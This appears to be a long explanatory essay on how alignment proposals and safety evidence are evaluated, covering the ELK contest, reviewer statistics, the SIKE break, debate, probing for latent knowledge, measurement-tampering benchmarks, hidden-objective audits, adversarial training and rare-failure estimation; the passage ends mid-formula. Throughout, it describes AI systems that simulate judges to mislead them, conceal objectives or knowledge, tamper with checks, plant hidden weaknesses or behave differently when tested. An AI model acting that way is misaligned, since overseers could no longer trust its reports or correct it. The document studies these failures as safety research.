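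The philosopher Karl Popper made the logical difference between proving and refuting famous in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes it. Likewise, one genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a training strategy always produces an honest reporter, but not the claim that it works 99% of the time. Even if the 99% claim is true, a hundred independent training runs have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Ten failures in a hundred runs would count strongly against it, because the chance of that result would be less than one in ten million if the claim were true. Popper accepted that no result strictly contradicts a claim about probability. He thought scientists should decide in advance how unlikely a result must be before they treat the claim as refuted.

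An imagined failure is an even weaker objection to a claim that the proposal is 99% likely to work. It shows only that the chance of failure is above zero, which the builder has already admitted. To refute the claim, the breaker has to argue that this failure and others like it have a combined probability of more than 1%.

Describing a failure usually takes less effort than designing a method. For example, in the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used one idea, a deliberately scrambled human simulator, against several kinds of entry. Since a human simulator contains a model of how people think, some entrants proposed penalising any reporter that another AI could easily turn into a predictor of human behaviour. ARC replied that training could produce a human simulator too scrambled to adapt, and that this simulator might still be simpler than a direct translator.

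Failure stories take little effort to produce, so they are a good way to filter ideas. But a long list of refuted proposals is weak evidence that a problem has no solution, especially when many of the proposals are similar, as they were in the ELK contest.

Critics get credit for stopping a bad proposal but often face no penalty for stopping a good one, because nobody goes on to build the method and discover the mistake. This encourages critics to object to everything, which makes their objections less informative. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of unsound proposals and 80% of sound ones. If a proposal had a 50% chance of being sound beforehand, this reviewer's objection lowers the chance only to 47%.

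### Replying to a counterexample

In *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in the 1960s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how people respond to counterexamples in mathematics. He imagined a class discussing a formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), which says that the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then somebody suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

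One pupil wants to exclude the case by declaring that a hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". A builder does the same thing by saying that the breaker's predictor isn't a realistic AI, without explaining why. Excluding a case is legitimate if there is an independent reason for it. Christiano had one when he discarded the AI that simulated its own computer, because such a simulation is impossible.

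The class could instead add a condition, for example that the formula applies only to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is safe but excludes many dented shapes for which the formula also works. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because its inner and outer surfaces are separate. The new condition is then that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed.

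In alignment, somebody must also be able to check the condition before relying on the method. Suppose a builder claims that the reporter is safe to use as long as its owner can follow every plan. That condition is useful because the owner can meet it by limiting the AI to simple plans. But if the builder claims that the reporter is honest as long as training finds the direct translator, the condition only repeats what the builder was supposed to show.

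The builder can also repair the method, but this makes it a new proposal, so reviewers have to search it again. Two contest entries, for example, tried to strengthen ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors by also penalising reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. The scrambled simulator defeated this version too, because it is not easy to adapt to other predictors.

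Another group of entrants made more progress. They proposed compressing the predictor's internal state so that it kept enough information to answer many questions but not enough to show what a person would believe. ARC replied that the most efficient compression might involve simulating a person. But the simplest way to do that would require listing every possible world, and ARC considered it a further pessimistic assumption that there is a shortcut that takes little computation.

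A reviewer can judge a repair by comparing what the breaker had to assume before and after it. If each new failure story needs more unlikely assumptions, the method is probably improving. If the breaker can reuse the old story with small changes, the repair has achieved little.

### What five unsuccessful reviewers show

Suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of being sound. Five reviewers examine it independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. None of them finds anything. (Assume that they never report a flaw in a sound proposal.)

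Let *p* be the initial probability that the proposal is sound, *d* the chance that a reviewer finds an existing flaw, and *n* the number of reviewers. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the proposal is sound after they all find nothing is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ).

If the proposal has a flaw, all five reviewers miss it with probability 1/32. If the probability that it has no flaw was 10% before the review, finding nothing raises it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/32), or about 78%. Popper would have objected to this calculation, because he held that a theory can survive severe tests without becoming more probable. But a reviewer who has to compare a proposal with a threshold needs some estimate of the probability that it has no flaw.

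The estimate depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If each had only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, their failure to find one would raise the probability from 10% to about 16%.

It also depends on their independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any flaw lies in a blind spot that all the reviewers share. With *b* for this chance, the formula becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ)).

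The probability that the proposal is sound is now only about 33%. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps, because they would all miss the same flaws. No number of them could raise the probability above 36%. A dangerous deployment might require 99.9% confidence, which would be possible only if the chance of a shared blind spot were below about 1 in 9,000.

Adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding another of the same kind. If a sixth reviewer has the same blind spot as the others and also finds nothing, the probability that the proposal has no flaw rises from 33% to 34%. If the sixth instead has a 50% chance of finding any flaw, including one the others cannot see, and finds nothing, the probability rises to about 50%. For an alignment proposal, the sixth reviewer might be someone who works on a different research programme or does not share the assumptions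 behind the method.

Real reviewers can share blind spots for many reasons. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Together, the papers suggest that the risk is low if they are treated as independent, but the risk could be much higher if all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave. The problem may be worse when AI agents do the research, because copies of the same model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

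We can measure how good reviewers are by hiding known errors in a body of research and counting how many they find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise like this. It helps to estimate *d* but is less useful for estimating *b*, because the people hiding the errors may share the reviewers' blind spots.

The reviewer also needs to know about searches that did find something. Suppose a builder takes an unsound proposal to ten panels, each with a 1/32 chance of missing the flaw. There is a 27% chance that at least one panel finds nothing, and the builder could report only that panel. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI-written papers. A developer can submit many of them to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

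### Eleven years of scrutiny: the SIKE cryptosystem

Cryptographers also rely on unsuccessful searches for flaws. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method for two people to agree on a secret key that would be safe even from quantum computers. With a larger team, they later developed it into a system called SIKE. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by the US standards agency NIST to choose new encryption methods.

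By then, researchers had studied the underlying problem for over a decade. Asecuritysite's *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022) lists a 2021 paper by Craig Costello called "The case for SIKE". Researchers had found attacks on some variants, but the best general attack they had found needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a very large number. For SIKEp434, one of the proposed versions, that is more than 10³² steps.

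Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a much faster attack. Their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reports that their program broke SIKEp434 in about an hour on a single processor core. According to Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), the program also took less than five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, and about 20 hours to break the strongest version of SIKE.

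The attack combined extra information that the two parties exchange under SIDH with a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani. Many people had looked for attacks, but most had not considered that theorem. By the calculation above, more cryptographers using the familiar techniques would have added little to the search, but one person who connected the problem to a different part of mathematics could break the system.

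SIKE is a single case, and people remember it because it failed. Other cryptosystems have survived much longer, and an estimate of how often long public scrutiny misses a fatal flaw would have to count them too. But unlike most alignment proposals, SIKE had a precise definition, code that anyone could run, and a cash prize for breaking part of it. If a flaw can survive eleven years under those conditions, a few months of unsuccessful objections to an informal proposal should reassure us very little.

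Jao accepted the result at once. In Jao (2022), *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, he called it "legitimate, and very impressive" and mentioned that SIDH might be repaired by starting from a randomly generated curve, about which the attacker would know less. But he warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Within weeks, Damien Robert showed how to break SIDH from any starting curve.

### Is checking easier than producing?

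Researchers took eleven years to find SIKE's flaw, but once they had, anybody could confirm it in minutes. This difference is central to a dispute about whether people could safely let AI systems do alignment research. If checking research is much easier than producing it, people could have AI systems write proposals and accept only the good ones.

Jan Leike, who was leading alignment research at OpenAI, defended this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. For research, he cited an experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet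 the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. If the committees accepted a quarter and agreed on 77%, each would have rejected about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues similarly report, based on NeurIPS experiments, that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. The reviewers did better than chance, but their agreement does not show that they were right, since both committees could have missed the same error.

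John Wentworth argued against the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Computer scientists often think of checking as easy because they study NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Wentworth offered a case outside that class. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

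A commenter replied that the checker can be choosy and, if it's unclear whether a program stops, ask for one that obviously does. A defender of the post answered that this fails when the program's author is trying to deceive the checker, because a bad program could be designed to look obviously fine. The defender added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

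The commenter's strongest point was that a second AI could look for problems and point them out. A security hole in software may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once found. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly after someone explained them.

Another reader asked how this would ever show that the software was safe. People could fix each problem the AI reported, but when it stopped reporting problems they would still have to decide whether to take that as evidence of safety. The answer depends on how likely the AI was to find and report a remaining flaw, as it did with the five human reviewers.

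Leike accepted some of these limits. He wrote that people may find it much harder to evaluate work designed to mislead them. His example was an AI that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would probably miss it. He also noted that reviewing suspicious code without running it might be harder than rewriting it from scratch.

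But he had a good reply to the claim that people cannot evaluate alignment research at all. If that were true, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Wentworth has since written, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that he and Paul Christiano disagree about AI mostly because they disagree about how easy it is to check solutions. If he thought checking was generally easy, he would also expect delegating work to AI to be workable.

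### Flaws that nobody can locate

The commenter assumes that someone who knows a claim is false can point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that this is not always possible. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge decides who is right. In their experiments, people played all three roles, and the questions were physics problems.

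They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A standard test shows that it has smaller prime factors but does not reveal them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these must be false. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which, because anyone who could always tell which was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

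Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, who might be persuaded that factoring is unusually hard. The physics arguments were more troubling. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a claim that sounds relevant, supports the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and repeats this step many times. Eventually the debater has assumed enough false claims to support almost anything, but neither debater knows which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying.

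An obfuscated argument is a long argument whose error is hard to locate, so a judge who examines it one step at a time learns very little. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. A judge who gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that only to about 50.3% after finding nothing wrong in those 100 steps.

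An argument is much easier to check if it can tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose it fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong. If it does fail, checking 100 steps at random will almost certainly turn up an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments that are either small enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive many errors. Researchers have since designed debate rules to avoid the problem, some with mathematical guarantees.

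Reviewers have good reason to prefer a short safety argument to a long one in which every step must be correct. But they should not reject a claim just because its supporters cannot explain it step by step. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience often gives experts good reasons for confidence that they cannot turn into an argument a layperson could check.

### Research written by AI

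Leike's plan depends on people evaluating alignment research that AI systems produce. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, an employer might be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not a bug the employee had deliberately hidden. The employer's review may still be adequate if there is good reason to think the employee is honest.

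This weakens Leike's reply about human researchers convincing one another. Researchers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to produce good work, but they may have less evidence that an AI is. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's earlier account of the plan, argued that if developers select the AI-written proposals that look best to human reviewers, they also select for proposals that fool those reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen without any intention to deceive, because training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

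Carlsmith is more hopeful about alignment research that people can test with experiments or check with mathematics, because they have a good record of evaluating such work. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in predicting the future, where they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them. ARC's builder and breaker arguments are largely of this second kind. Carlsmith proposes using AI for experimental research first, and using the results to find better ways of evaluating work that is harder to check.

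Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had completed all the engineering, but their experiments were too weak to answer the questions. One agent had to find signs inside a model that new data differed from the data it was built to handle. It tried six measures, found that none worked well, and concluded that looking inside the model had no advantage. The agent had treated a short, unsuccessful search as evidence that there was nothing to find, which one of the human reviewers called a "proof by example" fallacy.

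The agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems, including this one, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. In response, the agents mostly kept their methods and added caveats and conditions, as in Lakatos's classroom, until the papers claimed very little.

The experts rejected the papers in much less time than they had spent on their own research, which partly supports Leike. But the papers were obviously poor, so the test does not show whether experts would catch a subtle mistake in an impressive proposal. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues also could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

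The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better.

### Rules for critics

The attack on SIKE is a good model for an objection. Castryck and Decru said which features of the system they exploited, provided a program that anyone could run, and mentioned a change that might stop the attack. Critics of alignment proposals can rarely offer such a clear demonstration, but they can follow the same pattern.

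A critic should first state the assumption under attack, so that the builder knows what to defend and an experimenter knows what to test. One such objection is "This assumes that training will choose the direct translator when both reporters fit every label." "This might produce a deceptive model" is less useful because it applies to almost any method.

The critic should also estimate how likely the failure is, even if the estimate is a wide range such as 5% to 40%. A critic who only wants to show that the method can fail should make that clear, so that reviewers don't mistake the objection for a prediction.

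If critics receive credit for these estimates, the scoring method matters. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, a debater who claims 99.99% confidence will usually beat one who correctly says 98%, because the claim turns out to be true 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater loses about 0.10 points on average and the exaggerating one loses about 0.18. Reviewers could score critics this way whenever an experiment eventually settles the question.

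The critic should say what repair or evidence would persuade them to withdraw the objection. For the human simulator objection, this might be a penalty that favours the direct translator even when the predictor is very large. If the critic would accept no repair, they probably object to the whole approach, and the builder should know that before working for months on improvements.

Critics should also be accountable for their mistakes. Reviewers can test a few rejected proposals when doing so is safe and takes few resources, and keep a record of which critics rejected methods that later worked. They can also include claims they already know to be true or false among those the critics assess, since a critic who objects to all of them, or to none, isn't separating true claims from false ones.

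## Testing the proposal on real models

After an exchange on paper, a builder and a critic may disagree about only one assumption. For ARC's baseline strategy, they disagree about whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator when both fit every label. An experiment that produced a human simulator would prove that the failure can happen, while one that produced an honest reporter would support using the method under similar conditions. Experimenters can also measure quantities the argument depends on, such as the extra computation that honesty requires.

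Some results stay useful as models improve. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects alignment methods to depend on whether models can do certain tasks easily enough, such as modelling some human preferences. He notes that if 2021 models can do such a task, later models probably can too. Evidence that a reporter is honest doesn't carry over so easily. A small model's reporter may look honest only because the model has no information its judges lack, and the human simulator objection concerns models that have more information than their judges.

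### A probe that needs no labels

ARC treated ELK as a worst-case problem, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied it empirically in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looking for knowledge inside existing language models. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input. They trained it without human labels, so people's mistakes could not affect the training.

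Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

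The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because its training had already included most of the questions. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

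"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested whether models could be misled by prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from a model's internal activations, rose slightly on the same model, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore seemed to contain correct answers that its output did not give. However, prompts that began with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the extra text rather than the wrong answers.

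The experiment could not test for the human simulator. People knew the answers to the questions, so a probe that tracked what an informed person would say could have scored as well as one that tracked the truth. Burns and colleagues also did not test models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable way to do it.

### What else the probe could find

CCS assumes that few features in a model besides truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many other features do. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe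 that tracks truth from one that tracks whether the number of letters is even.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones in the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the extra word was added, and many of the probes learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

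They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with a question asking for the model's own opinion. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion regardless of the review.

In another experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts by topic and deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about a new company, though they were usually right about other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values.

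This is the closest any of the early experiments came to producing a human simulator by accident. Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film review experiment, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text. That explanation is less convincing for the company experiment, because Alice had not yet said anything about the new company.

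They expect better consistency rules to have the same weakness. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent remaining difference once CCS has removed the difference between the two endings. Researchers can remove a known distraction such as "Banana", but a simulated person's opinion is harder to remove if it looks just like knowledge.

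### Alice, Bob and 96 quirky models

ARC's baseline depends on a reporter generalising from easy questions to hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested a version of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, on addition problems Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 22 = 63.

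Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Two kinds of probe fit Alice's questions equally well, one that predicts the correct answer and one that predicts the model's output. They give different answers only on Bob's questions, much as ARC's two reporters differ only where people would be fooled.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probing method averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and one trained with correct answers reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder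 than the ones in training.

The result depended on which layer the probe read. Probes in the middle layers mostly gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggested using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as a probe in the best layer. A developer can apply this rule without knowing any of Bob's answers. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked better, so it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

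CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it could use all the questions, including Bob's, without labels. Burns and colleagues had designed it for the second setting, so this suggests that avoiding human labels had no direct benefit here.

Another method learned what the model's activations looked like on Alice's easy questions and raised an alarm when they looked unusual. It didn't try to find the right answer, but it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An alarm like this could help the owner of the SmartVault reject a suspicious plan without knowing where the diamond would end up.

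In this study, something like a human simulator appeared in the later layers and was mostly absent from the middle ones. This is encouraging for the baseline strategy because the honest answer was present and simple probes often found it. But Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and his name in the prompt signalled when to make them. Human judges, by contrast, would make mistakes that nobody had labelled, in situations they didn't understand.

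### A diamond in a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list that contains an object called Diamond. A robber and a protector each run a few commands. Three checks then measure the hardness and shine of the contents and test whether the list's description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other commands rewrite the shine and description checks so that they always pass.

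The training data included trusted cases, in which the checks were always right, and untrusted cases, in which they were sometimes wrong. Roger and colleagues wanted a detector that could tell a real diamond from successful tampering when all three checks were positive. They made three more datasets of this kind. One contained stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, and another contained programs that pass their tests but don't work.

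One of the better detectors was a probe trained to recognise failed tampering. If two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody may have tampered with the first two. The researchers hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that fooled all three checks. It beat the simplest methods on the vault, the stories and a third, more artificial dataset. None of the more elaborate methods helped much with the faulty programs.

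Four methods clearly beat the simplest ones on the vault. According to the paper's main text, none of the four came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all four did. A reviewer who wanted to rely on the result would have to check the data.

A human simulator would have an AUROC of about 0.5 here, because real and fake diamonds look the same to someone who sees only the checks. In the stories, some probes trained on trusted cases scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate successful deception above real success. They had learned something from the easy cases that tended to give the wrong answer in the hard ones. This was the kind of bad generalisation that ARC feared, though it wasn't necessarily human simulation.

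The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether a detector could find tampering, but not whether an AI would learn to tamper during training.

### Models with something to hide

Later experiments used models that researchers had trained to conceal something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by a reward model, a system that scores another model's answers during training. The model did this even in ways that its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective by examining the training data, the model's behaviour and its activations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

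A model that works out what its judge likes is closely related to the human simulator. Marks and colleagues showed that such a model can exist and that investigators with good access can expose it. They produced it on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

Cywiński and colleagues studied models that use knowledge they deny having. For instance, a model might answer as if it knew the user was a woman but deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a second, weaker model acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret. With ordinary prompts, the auditor succeeded more often when it also had information from inside the secretive model. The same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned the secret, did not help. This control helps rule out the possibility that the auditor guessed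 the secret from the prompt alone.

The human simulator was again untestable, because the researchers had chosen the secret and knew the right answer.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that this is a general problem. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and they don't have enough. A model that says something false may be deceiving people, but it may also be mistaken or playing a role the prompt gave it. Mallen and colleagues' models, for example, may have represented Bob's answers as Bob's opinion rather than as their own lies. A detector that works on such models might miss a model that was deceiving people for its own reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds and think these would help but not be enough.

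Work in 2026 has moved from reading a model's activations towards training the model to report them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model a second personality that can use the model's internal states directly, on the theory that a model can explain its own computations better than an outside system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* labels training data with the quality of human oversight, from poor to good. After training, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

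A breaker could reply that a human simulator can also imitate a very good evaluator, as the patient simulator did in ARC's game. To rule this out, experimenters would need questions that the model can answer and its best evaluators can't, plus an independent way to check the answers afterwards. They could hide the answers from the evaluators until the end. That would be a fair test of the method at one level of difficulty, but the builder would still have to argue that it works at the next.

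### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

A method can also pass every ordinary test and still fail too often. Redwood Research, where Roger and Greenblatt worked, had earlier tried to make a language model almost perfectly reliable at one simple task. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had a model continue stories and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury. Such a description would harm nobody, but the researchers treated it as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

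Researchers trained a classifier to reject continuations that described injuries. People then searched for examples that fooled it, sometimes with software that suggested which words to change, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. Attacking a system and then training it on the successful attacks is called adversarial training.

On ordinary stories, even the first version of the classifier cut the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Later training made the classifier harder to attack. The average time people needed to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the software, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

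Redwood at first described this as a success, but later in 2022 the researchers wrote that their original account had been too positive. They had wanted a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and they had fallen well short. Injuries still turned up in random samples, adversarial training had not reduced how often they appeared, and some of the remaining failures were blatant.

This was an easy case because anybody could recognise an injury, the researchers controlled the whole system, and the classifier was not trying to deceive them. The researchers' difficulties don't show that near-perfect reliability is impossible, since they tried only some of the available techniques on a model that is now old. But a developer who expects a few rounds of adversarial training to remove every failure should explain why it will work better than it did here.

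### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

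A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. Running them may be affordable, but checking the results would take 50,000 hours if a person had to spend a minute on each.

The rule assumes that the checker notices every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 30/*n*, and the developer needs thirty million trials. A human simulator fails only where people are fooled, so it could pass any number of trials graded by people and still have a high true failure rate.

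The trials also have to resemble deployment. Testing a system on three million questions from students gives little evidence of how it will behave when a criminal looks for a weakness, or when it works unsupervised for days. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently once deployed. Similar trials also add less evidence than their number suggests, because a million slightly altered versions of one question may reveal little more than the original.

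Asking one reporter three million questions tests that reporter three million times, but it tests the training method that produced it only once. ARC's objection is about the method. To show with 95% confidence that training produces a human simulator less than 0.1% of the time, a developer would have to train about 3,000 reporters independently and find that every one was honest. This would be prohibitively expensive for a large model. Examining the particular model the developer wants to deploy is more practical, which is why evidence from inside the model is so valuable.

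### Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC's researchers have looked for a way around the rule of three. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton try to estimate how often a model will produce a particular output when the output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

One approach is importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make a rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate to account for that choice. Suppose a model fails on one input in a hundred million. If researchers can choose inputs in a way that makes every failure a million times more common, they will see about 100 failures in 10,000 trials. They then divide the observed rate of 1% by a million to estimate the true rate, with an error of roughly 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a hundred million trials to find a single failure.

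The other approach estimates how often a model will produce the output without having to produce it. Researchers run the model on ordinary inputs and record how close it comes. A language model gives every possible next word a score and, in the simplest case, picks the word with the highest one. If the forbidden word's score falls short of the highest by five standard deviations on average, and the shortfall follows a bell curve, the model will pick that word about three times in ten million. The estimate is only as good as the assumption about the curve, because the sample contains no failures to check it against.

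Wu and Hilton tested both methods on very small language models, for which they could find the true probabilities by brute force. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

A breaker can object that importance sampling may miss a whole type of failure if the researchers look in the wrong place. The estimate will then be too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. The second approach might do better because it relies on how the model computes its answer, not on finding a bad input. That would suit ARC, which worries about failures nobody has thought of.

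Neither method can yet support a claim about deployment. Both require an exact description of the inputs the model will receive, which nobody has for the real world. The forbidden output also has to be something a computer can recognise, such as a particular word. "The model deceives its owner" is much harder to specify, and doing so for questions that people can't check is a large part of ELK.

### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

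AI systems can now do much of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small language model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

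For each problem, Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five public tests. On each test they calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

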